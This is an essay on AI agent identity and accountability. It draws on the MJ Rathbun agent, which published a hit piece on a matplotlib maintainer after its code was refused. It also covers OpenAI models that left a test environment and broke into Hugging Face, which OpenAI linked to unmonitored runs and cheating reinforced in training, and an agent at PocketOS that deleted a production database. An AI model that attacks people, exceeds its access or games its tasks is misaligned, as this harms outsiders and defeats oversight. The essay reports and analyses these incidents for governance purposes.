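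The post ran to about 1,100 words. It complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he refused the contribution because Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, as volunteers have limited time to review them. He had also written up this task so that a beginner could learn from it, which took him longer than doing the task himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

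The attack persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his reply or the full discussion. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

### What the operator did

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh published parts of the operator's account along with the agent's SOUL.md. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment", to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It had its own accounts on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

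The agent scheduled most of its own work. On the operator's instructions, it created reminders to look for projects, submit code and answer comments, and it kept a blog where the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. The operator described giving it "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

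The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. Between these two denials, the account reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably a slip for "did not". After the agent reported the bad reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

SOUL.md opened with the statement that the agent was a "scientific programming God". It also included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Another rule prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". One version of OpenClaw's default file has the line "When in doubt, ask before acting externally". MJ Rathbun's file did not have this line, and it is unclear whether the operator or the agent deleted it, or whether the file started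 from a version without it.

It is also unclear how much of the file the agent wrote. OpenClaw's default text invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on and may have picked up ideas there. But the line on free speech contains the misspelling "1st ammendment", and Shambaugh reads the file's spelling mistakes as signs of a human author. Language models rarely misspell common words, so the operator probably wrote at least that line and either forgot or preferred not to say so.

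### How much anyone can know

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in a chat window while pretending to be an agent. One of his main pieces of evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, which he found ran day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in.

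This is good evidence against a human author, since nobody stays up for 59 hours to submit code, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the operator gave an order. An agent on a timer would show the same pattern if its operator had sent one message at the eighth hour asking for an angry blog post. The speed of the research and the style of the writing have the same limitation. The main evidence that the operator gave no order is the operator's word, the agent's apology and the lack of any other attacks, so 75% seems a little high.

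There are also general reasons for doubt. 404 Media pointed out that Moltbook contained a great deal of human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour, and Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University estimate of 54%. No outsider has seen a log of the agent's activity beyond GitHub, and the operator has not said which company's model wrote the post.

### Changing one part at a time

The attack began "I just had my first pull request to matplotlib closed" (a pull request is a proposed change to the code). *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) warns that a single name and a single "I" can hide model weights, retrieved memories, standing instructions and several calls to a model. One way to find out which of these parts mattered is to imagine changing one and keeping the rest the same.

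| Change | What carries on | Probable effect on attacks like this one |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the model | name, files, accounts | depends on the model, since some would refuse |
| Stop the run | everything, and the timer starts another run | delays them |
| Delete the memory but keep SOUL.md | personality, accounts | removes the agent's record of this refusal, but not its likely response to the next one |
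| Rewrite SOUL.md | memory, accounts | makes them less likely |
| Copy the files to a second machine | two agents with the same notes | makes them possible from both |
| Replace the operator | everything else | depends on how closely the new one watches |

The operator swapped models repeatedly, but to everyone else MJ Rathbun remained the same contributor, so the name did not refer to a model. Whether the attack happened may still have depended on which model was running. Shambaugh believes that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write something like it through their own websites, though a model that refuses a plain request for an attack might write one if asked to "respond" to unfair treatment. An investigator could test this by giving several models the published SOUL.md and the text of Shambaugh's refusal, many times each, and counting how often each model writes an attack.

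The run that wrote the post is the best answer to the narrow question of what caused the words to appear, but it had ended long before anyone could complain to it. A different run almost certainly wrote the apology, and it could get information about the attack only from stored text or the web.

Blaming the agent itself is hardest when its files have been copied. People already move agents this way. Nous Research, which makes a rival program called Hermes, offers a tool that imports an OpenClaw agent's SOUL.md, memory and list of permitted commands. If someone had copied MJ Rathbun the day after the attack, both machines would have held first-person notes about publishing the attack, though it came from only one of them. The second machine's owner would have had no part in the attack but, after reading the notes, would have had good reason to expect another.

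On balance, the tests suggest that people used "MJ Rathbun" to mean the configuration and its stored state. This identification doesn't shift any blame from the operator, who chose the models, set the timer, supplied the accounts and was the only candidate who could have decided to stop.

### What Chalmers thinks we talk to

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem for ordinary chatbots. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that users are talking to a "quasi-agent", something with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and asks what exactly that is. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his four main candidates:

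- The model is an abstract function. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones.
- A hardware instance is a particular machine running the model. But one machine handles many users at once, and a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to California.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. If the company switches to another model halfway through, the user would from then on be talking to something else.
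- A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

Chalmers prefers the thread. He wants something that really processes the user's messages, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, and has reasonably coherent quasi-beliefs that match the ones it appears to have. A thread can meet these conditions even when the hardware and the model both change.

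The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the model's general similarity to itself last through the conversation, which he considers too little to make up a continuing individual. He calls the user's impression of one a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript passes from one word to the next. While a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, each of the 80 layers has 8 channels reaching back to each earlier token. By the 101st token, there are 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because a different model cannot take over these connections.

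Their reply is convincing for a single conversation, but not for MJ Rathbun. When OpenClaw starts a fresh run, the intermediate results are gone and the new run has only text, so Birch's description of what carries over is about right. A thread in Chalmers's sense also belongs to one conversation, whereas MJ Rathbun's files linked its exchanges with the operator to its dealings with strangers on GitHub. We would have to broaden the idea of a thread to include shared notes.

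Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the search for the physical thing behind the conversation is interesting but a dead end. That seems right for deciding who should be accountable to Shambaugh. A few pages of text were enough to keep the agent's behaviour recognisable for days, whether or not anything in it counted as an individual.

### Should an agent have to have a memory?

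Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, would make memory part of the definition of an agent. The article complains that researchers use the same word for a group of language models that make medical decisions and for programs that learn to play hide and seek. Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

- environmental impact: the system takes actions that change its surroundings in a lasting and measurable way
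- goal-directed behaviour: it pursues objectives by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts them to circumstances
- state awareness: it keeps an updated representation of its surroundings, which influences its decisions and persists between interactions

Systems that pass can score higher or lower on five scales: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning, and autonomy. Basic chatbots and programs that only classify data fail. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner passes because it stores a map and a cleaning history, but Russell and Norvig's two-square cleaner would fail because it stores nothing. The law firm's original script has lasting effects and a log, but it doesn't plan, so it probably fails too. MJ Rathbun passes easily if its files count as part of the system, though the language model alone would fail.

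Some researchers, including Andrew Ng, prefer a broad use of "agent" that leaves room for new ideas. Bent answers that the word is now so broad that it hinders research, and that the five scales keep some flexibility. Bent also considers the objection that nobody can impose a vocabulary on a whole field, and replies that researchers can adopt the scheme as it proves useful. Bent does not address in either reply whether persistence should be a minimum requirement.

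The phrase "between interactions" is ambiguous. If an interaction is one command and its result, PocketOS's coding agent kept state between interactions, because each result went into the text for the next step, but if it is a whole conversation, the agent may have kept none. The definition might therefore exclude an agent that deleted a production database, which makes it a poor guide to danger. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the deletion depended on an earlier conversation.

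A legal definition of "agent" that required persistence would also be easy to abuse. A company could wipe its software's memory after every task and say that it no longer had an agent. Bent already has a scale for consistency over time, and persistence would do less harm as part of that scale than as a requirement. Persistence matters a good deal once something has gone wrong, which is a reason to record it but not to make it part of the definition.

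### Responsibility for something that keeps running

The operator could not have predicted this particular post, but could read the file behind every run, which was a page of plain English. Nobody can read the learned settings of Matthias's lift. An agent that offers code to strangers will often meet refusals, and this one had instructions not to stand down and not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it, so some kind of quarrel was foreseeable. A published attack was less foreseeable. Shambaugh himself finds the file remarkable mainly for how ordinary it is, with no instruction to do harm and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training.

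That excuse is much weaker for the six days afterwards. In the Quoine case, the majority also considered what the person running a program learned after writing it, which is sensible for anything that keeps running. During those six days, the operator knew what the agent could do and that the same file would shape its next run, so telling it to act more professionally was a very small response.

Nobody can read everything such an agent does, because a 30-minute timer alone would start 118 runs in 59 hours. But an operator can require approval for the few actions that affect outsiders, such as publishing a post about a named person, and can check any change to SOUL.md. That file included an instruction to report changes to it, but it was only an instruction, and the operator was telling the agent not to ask questions. The virtual machine protected the operator's data but did not protect Shambaugh.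 OpenClaw's developers share the responsibility because they shipped a program that let the agent rewrite its own personality file without anyone's approval.

Stored files can also be evidence, and better evidence than the explanation PocketOS's agent gave after the deletion. A dated history of SOUL.md would show when "Don't stand down" appeared, and the surrounding logs might show who added it. Shambaugh asked for that history but received only a single version, from an anonymous person with a motive to play down their own part. The agent's blog had a matching copy without the last few lines, which supports the authenticity of the text but not the operator's story of how it came about. Files that an agent can overwrite are useful to an investigator only if something else keeps the old versions.

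No one in particular was held responsible in this case. Shambaugh contrasts it with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using AI-invented quotations attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, the reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to be angry with. The operator of MJ Rathbun offered what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology and risked very little by doing so. If Shambaugh sued in California, AB 316 would prevent the operator from arguing that the AI had acted autonomously, but Shambaugh would first need the operator's name.

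The agent posted a comment disputing its operator's responsibility. It argued that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, and asked what an operator could do beyond "adding a system prompt note". Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, because in it the agent also claimed to have deployed itself. The argument is wrong in any case, because an operator has far more control over an agent than an employer has over an employee. The operator could have stopped the timer, cancelled the GitHub credentials, changed the model, or rewritten the personality overnight.

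It makes sense to stop the timer and cancel the credentials first, then save a copy of everything before changing or deleting the files. Stopping only the current run achieves little while the timer is on, and deleting the files immediately destroys the evidence. Shambaugh requested roughly this when he asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. Because Shambaugh published SOUL.md in full, anyone can now start another agent with the same personality, though without the old credentials it would have to use a different account.

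## What laws and registers count as one agent

A government that wanted to register, insure or fine every agent would need to know how many there were. If somebody copied MJ Rathbun's files to a second machine, the government would have to decide whether that made one agent or two, though the answer would hardly matter to Shambaugh.

Suppose a recruitment firm uses one language model in three configurations. One answers applicants' questions, one ranks applications and one books interviews. On Monday the firm starts 1,000 runs: 600 chats, 300 rankings and 100 bookings. In 100 of the chats, an applicant reopens a conversation from earlier that day. Fifty of the ranking runs each start four further runs to check an applicant's qualifications, which adds 200. The firm has registered nothing, and an imaginary law sets a fine of €100 for each unregistered agent.

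| What counts as one agent | Number | Total fine |
|---|---|---|
| the model | 1 | €100 |
| each configuration | 3 | €300 |
| each run that the firm itself started | 1,000 | €100,000 |
| each conversation or task, counting a reopened chat once | 1,100 | €110,000 |
| each run | 1,200 | €120,000 |
| each run, plus each group of runs that work together | 1,250 | €125,000 |

A fine per run would barely reflect the harm done. The 600 chats would cost the firm €60,000 even if every answer was correct, while a ranking configuration that rejected everyone over 40 would cost it €50,000. The firm also couldn't predict the fine, because the model controls when further runs start. And it could save almost €50,000 by ranking all 300 applications and checking the qualifications in one long run.

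A fine per configuration is easier to predict, but the firm could save €200 by merging its three configurations into one. This would make the software more dangerous, because the part that chats with strangers would have access to the rankings and the interview calendar.

### Duties on companies

The European Union's AI Act mostly avoids the problem by regulating AI systems and models, whatever people call them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act neither defines "AI agent" nor treats agents as a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system or model and put it on the market or into use, and on deployers, who use a system in their work.

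The recruitment firm has one general-purpose model, and the model's maker has to meet the duties for such models. These duties are stricter if the Commission decides that the model poses a systemic risk. That decision can depend on how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use.

Each configuration has its own purpose, so the firm probably has three AI systems. Since August 2026, the system that chats with applicants has had to tell them it is an AI. The Act treats ranking job applicants as a high-risk use, so further requirements will apply to the ranking system from December 2027. Few duties apply to booking interviews. A firm that wrote its own ranking configuration may be the system's provider as well as its deployer.

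The number of runs doesn't change any of this, and the Act has no fine per agent. For most breaches of these duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for a small firm. An authority can consider how many applicants the firm harmed without deciding how many agents harmed them. The European Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary, so a separate category for them might still come.

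Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government body, has written guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI* lists its main recommendations:

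- choose suitable uses, and limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data
- decide at which points a person has to approve what the agent does
- test agents and control which services they can reach
- give end users what they need to use agents responsibly

The recruitment firm would do most of this work separately for each of its three configurations, because the booking software needs a calendar and the ranking software doesn't. It would face no fine under the framework itself. Singapore may go further. In October 2026 the government said it was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous systems, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A month later, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported on a parliamentary motion about a national digital identity infrastructure. The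 minister who replied, Jasmin Lau, said Singapore was working on safeguards and standards for agents.

Duties on companies work well when it is clear which company to look for, as it was for Moffatt, but they didn't help Shambaugh, who knew only the name of an account.

### Identifiers for single conversations

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each "instance" of a system, meaning roughly one user's chat session. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. An instance's ID would contain a unique string and information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and links to any instances that started it or that it started.

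Software is easier to copy than an aircraft, so they need rules for what gets a new ID:

- A saved conversation that a user reopens keeps its old ID.
- If a user asks for a different reply and carries on from both versions, each branch gets its own ID, because the two can now behave differently.
- An instance that combines two others gets a new ID with links to both.
- A fine-tuned model, meaning one that somebody has trained further, counts as a new system.

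By these rules the recruitment firm has 1,100 instances, so a fine of €100 per ID would total €110,000. But Chan and colleagues want IDs for tracing, not for counting or fining. The first part of each ID would name the system and the second the instance. Since the firm uses one model throughout, all 1,100 IDs might begin the same way, and under a law based only on the first part, the firm might have just one agent.

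Tracing does need an ID this specific. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it starts several other agents to make them, perhaps through different AI companies. The telephone company records the ID of the agent making each call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the calling agents back to the original agent and its user. Police could often do the same by tracing internet addresses, and Chan and colleagues concede that in this case IDs might do no more than save time.

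IDs also have to be hard to fake. A browser can send a false user-agent string, and an AI system could claim a false name just as easily. So the issuer would need to sign each ID cryptographically and tie it to the output of the instance it identifies. Otherwise, a scammer could use an innocent person's ID, and the police might trust it.

MJ Rathbun would have been an awkward case for this scheme. Its operator switched between models, so it would have had several system identifiers. When a fresh run reads OpenClaw's memory files, the company that supplies the model may see only a new conversation that begins with some text. Chan and colleagues recognise that users can break the link between instances by copying text from one to another. A persistent agent could therefore leave hundreds of IDs with nothing to show that they belonged to the same agent.

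Even one of those IDs might have been enough for Shambaugh. If GitHub had required an ID with every submission, it could have asked the company that issued the ID who held the account. That wouldn't work if someone ran a downloaded model on their own computer, a case Chan and colleagues leave for later work.

IDs also put privacy at risk, because websites could use them like cookies to track an assistant, and through it a person, across sites. The paper therefore recommends only limited trials, mainly where an AI system makes large payments or contacts people. That seems about right, since an applicant who asks the recruitment firm's chatbot about parking doesn't need a permanent record of the conversation.

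Commercial platforms already distinguish between a stored configuration and a running instance of it. In the documentation for Anthropic's Managed Agents service, an "agent" is a stored choice of model, instructions and tools, and a "session" is a running instance of that agent. By that definition, the recruitment firm has three agents, however many sessions it starts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has treated the matter as open. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, its cybersecurity centre asked whether an agent's identifying data should be fixed or last only for a task. The recruitment firm would have three agent identities if the data were fixed, and more than a thousand if they lasted only for a task.

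A log could record both. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend recording where an agent came from, what it was authorised to do and the circumstances in which it acted, so that investigators can see how authority passed from one agent to another. If the recruitment firm's log recorded only that "the ranking agent" rejected someone, investigators could not tell whether the mistake was made by the run that ranked the application or by one of the four that checked qualifications.

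### Degrees instead of a label

A law that applied only to "agents" would also need to define which systems are agents, and the companies that sell them don't agree. CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a brief from a Washington think tank, compares vendors' definitions on seven features: autonomy, use of a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy is the only feature that all the vendors require, and they disagree about what it means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has used a rudimentary agent. The recruitment firm's chat configuration is therefore an agent on McKinsey's view but may not be on IBM's, which would reduce the fine per configuration to €200.

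The brief is mainly about military purchasing, where this confusion can be expensive. If a contract requires "agentic capabilities" without saying what the system must do, vendors can meet the requirement with either a chatbot or a system that acts on its own.

Some researchers prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. In 2025, the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed four dimensions for describing a system: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). The recruitment firm's booking configuration would score fairly high on autonomy if it sends invitations without asking anyone, but low on goal complexity. The ranking configuration might score low on autonomy but fairly high on goal complexity, even though it uses the same model.

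Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a single scale, based on what is left for the user to do. They illustrate it with a request for research on how generative AI has affected the American economy:

1. Operator: the user plans and does the research, and the agent helps when asked, for example by suggesting search terms.
2. Collaborator: the two divide the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over.
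3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge.
4. Approver: the user's main job is to approve or refuse what the agent proposes.
5. Observer: the user only watches.

The model, the tools and the request can stay the same at every level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. This helps assign responsibility, because a developer who removes an approval step can't blame the model's intelligence for the result. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency but a lot of autonomy.

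"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. Since the level depends on the design, the recruitment firm would presumably need three certificates, one for each configuration. If the law required registration only at the observer level, and only the booking configuration was at that level, the firm would have one agent to register and a fine of €100.

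The firm could escape even that by adding an approval button. A recruiter who has to approve 100 bookings a day may soon click without reading them, much as Vasquez stopped watching the road. Another problem is that Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If a ranking run starts four other runs to check qualifications, it is their user. If it approves each of their steps, they count as closely supervised, even though no person has reviewed them. A law based on these levels would have to require a human approver.

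A CSIS brief proposes classifying systems by their place in an organisation. CSIS wants NIST, the Defense Department's AI office and the White House budget office to define a simple scheme. Buyers would record what each system can start by itself and what needs approval, where it fits in the workflow, whether it works with people or with other agents, and who is responsible when it acts. CSIS also asks how earlier design choices shape the system's output and which human routines the system disrupts.

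A record of delegated authority is more useful than another definition of "agent", mainly because somebody has to write down who is responsible before anything goes wrong. But a system's delegated authority can differ from its actual access, as it did at PocketOS, where nobody would have written down that the coding agent could delete the live database. The record therefore needs a second column for what the system's credentials allow.

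### Making the agent itself answerable

Under all these schemes, people and companies have to pay. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in a 2025 chapter on an economy of AI agents, discuss giving agents legal personhood and their own assets, so that a victim could sue an agent and collect money from it. But the court would first have to identify the agent being sued.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it is to count the AI actors involved in an event. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults a model from another company, sends out a group of cheap open models and works with the household's Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running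 the copy that approved the change.

They think the law needs two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links what an AI does to a human or company, which is the purpose of Chan and colleagues' IDs. "Thick" identity divides AIs into units with stable goals of their own, so that a penalty can influence the right one. To show why goals matter, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, a court has to treat them as one. By this reasoning, the recruitment firm's 1,200 runs could be one agent, three or 1,200, depending on each run's goals, and nobody knows how to check what those goals are.

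One proposal would have AI agents organize themselves within a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The government would keep a public register of A-corps and their owners, and each A-corp would have a cryptographic key. The AI that held the key could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100, and a bank could check a permission in a fraction of a second. Whatever an AI did with a valid permission would be the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could never argue that one of its AIs had exceeded its authority.

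Arbel and colleagues expect this to produce units with consistent goals. Any AI needs money and computing power to get anything done, and an A-corp could lose both in a lawsuit. The AI in charge would therefore share control only with AIs it expected to use the A-corp's money for the same ends. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

The recruitment firm would then have as many agents as it had A-corps. It could set up one and face a €100 fine for leaving it off some other register, or set up three and face €300. According to the paper, the cost of registration should stop anyone from setting up 1,200.

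But firms may also split themselves up to protect their assets. Arbel and colleagues cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case. A taxi had injured a pedestrian, who alleged that the owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable.

The same thing could happen with A-corps. Suppose the recruitment firm moves its ranking configuration into an A-corp with €5,000 in assets, and 40 rejected applicants win €1,000 each. They could collect only an eighth of what they were owed, unless a court made the firm pay the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues*, which discusses corporations as a model for AI, notes that shareholders are normally liable for a corporation's debts only if they have committed some kind of misconduct. Air Canada, too,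 would have had a much better argument if its chatbot really had been a separate legal entity.

Arbel and colleagues reply that owners with limited liability would still lose what they had invested. Courts could also hold owners personally liable if the A-corp had too little money for its business or served to hide a fraud, and owners who gave harmful instructions would get no protection. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register, and they are willing to drop it if it works badly.

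These are reasonable answers, but they leave the victim with more to prove. Today a rejected applicant can sue the firm that used the software. With an A-corp in between, the applicant would also have to show why the firm should pay. Compulsory insurance that pays the victim first, as in the British rules for self-driving cars, would deal with much of the problem.

A penalty may also have little influence on the AI. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a reply to the proposal, objects that it wrongly treats AI agents as persistent and stable. That is partly unfair, since the A-corp is supposed to persist even if every AI in it changes. But a ranking run that lasts three minutes will have ended long before a court awards damages. A later run will behave differently only if somebody changes the configuration or adds the loss to the text that the model reads. At the recruitment firm, a manager would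 probably do this, and would have the same reason to act if the firm had to pay. The deterrent makes more sense for an AI that manages a budget for months and can read its own accounts.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (Arbel et al., 2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. The bill would create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Each company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name, and its assets would be available to pay for harm its agents caused. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the economic and political system. The post supports the general idea but argues that the naming rule would label these companies without controlling them. The bill doesn't require cryptographic keys or disclosure of who ultimately owns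 each company, so a victim might not be able to find out which company's agent caused the harm.

That criticism also weakens the case for personhood, because the register and the keys would help a victim even if the agent owned nothing. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose such a register, which would list AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company, much as a car register lists vehicles and their keepers. But their definition of an agent is broad enough to include copies, agents that other agents create, and systems of several agents acting together. If every run counts as a system, the recruitment firm would have to register 1,200 runs and 50 groups, and would owe €125,000. Some runs would be registered twice, alone and as part of a group.

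A car register has one entry per car and leaves the details of each trip to other records. The recruitment firm could likewise register its three configurations under its own name and keep a log of all 1,200 runs. A rejected applicant would then know whom to sue, and the log would help identify which run made the mistake.

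## Models that broke into Hugging Face: tool, agent or company

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For a few days Hugging Face, like Shambaugh, did not know who was behind the software. Then OpenAI came forward, so nobody needed a register to find the company. People have since argued about whether OpenAI or its models did the hacking, and whether a company has broken any American law if nobody there told the models to do it.

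### How the descriptions changed

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It also mentioned "the attacker" and "the attacker's agents", and Hugging Face reported the matter to law enforcement. The company therefore seems to have thought that a hostile person or group had started the agents. On that reading, "autonomous" means that no human chose each step, though a human may have chosen the target. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public register, mentioned the agent but no attacker.

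On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. The announcement identified the models' owner but described only the models as acting. OpenAI wrote that they had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test. The announcement's title, about OpenAI and Hugging Face partnering to address a security incident, presented OpenAI as one of the companies dealing with the problem. The word "models" also leaves out the harness that carried out the commands and the people who started the tests. Further down, OpenAI did mention that it had deliberately left some of its usual safeguards off.

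Accounts of the breach named different actors. ABC7 reported that OpenAI's technology "acted on its own", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* attributed the breach to a single model, although the article reported a combination of models. In a Scientific American headline, OpenAI's agent "went rogue". *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, cited the Scientific American article but traced the incident to "decisions OpenAI made". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* attributed the breach to the company most directly, calling it "OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face".

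The phrase "went rogue" suggests a disobedient employee, as "rogue customer AI" did in the PocketOS case. "OpenAI's cyberattack" misleads in the opposite way by suggesting that someone at OpenAI planned the attack, and no evidence of that has come out.

On 26 August OpenAI revised its earlier account, which had attributed the intrusion to a combination of models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it primarily to an "internal-only research model", though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had called the research model "pre-release" in July, but later explained that it had never meant to release it.

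One main model can be counted as many agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. This report uses "runs" for what Painter called agents. In some other runs, the model declined to join in.

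OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. The cause of the break-in is therefore best described as a model in a particular configuration, which people at OpenAI had chosen, rather than the model alone. OpenAI's response fits this description better than its wording does, because it both blocked its own researchers from using the research model and tightened the safeguards around its other tests.

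### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI wrote that "this incident should never have occurred" and was fairly frank about its own part in it:

- It had not extended the safeguards on its released products to all its internal tests.
- It already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The version it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.
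- One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.
- Its training had reinforced elaborate forms of cheating, which may have made the research model more likely to try them.

Here OpenAI admits causal responsibility and much of the blame, but not liability. It also described the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The security expert Marcus Hutchins had joked about OpenAI's July announcement that if he had committed a felony hack, his press release would have been "written by lawyers, not my marketing team".

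Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "the first autonomous agent cyber attack", but he took his requests to OpenAI's executives, who, unlike the agents, could provide what he wanted. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the requests included $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences.

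OpenAI published its account voluntarily, so publication alone is not accountability in Bovens's sense. Regulators who can demand documents and impose penalties could hold the company accountable in that sense, and by September one of them was taking an interest.

### "What do we do about the tool?"

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he criticised human-like language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, we would not ask, "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that he also insisted that "audit trails tell the real story". An audit trail is a record of what people asked a system to do, what they permitted and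 what it then did. Mike Masnick (2026), of the blog Techdirt, took a similar view of the incident, writing that the bots had done "literally what they were asked to do", which was to achieve a goal by any means necessary.

OpenAI's account looks like the opposite. It describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as being told to do something. Suppose the law firm's office manager asks an agent to open a client's password-protected file, and the agent breaks into the client's server to find the password. Ferguson could say that the agent did as it was told, because the file is now open, while the manager could say that nobody told it to break into a server. Both would be right, since the agent pursued the goal it was given but ignored limits that any employee would have understood. The law firm Alston &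 Bird (2026) similarly describes "rogue" agents as possibly just pursuing an assigned goal by methods outside their authorised scope.

Ferguson is right to prefer records to labels, but the records in this case don't show a tool simply following orders. OpenAI published a line from one agent's reasoning: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF" (HF is Hugging Face). The model wrote this during the run, not in reply to an accusation, so it is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession. The line suggests that the instructions did not cover Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the break-in did not improve the models' test scores.

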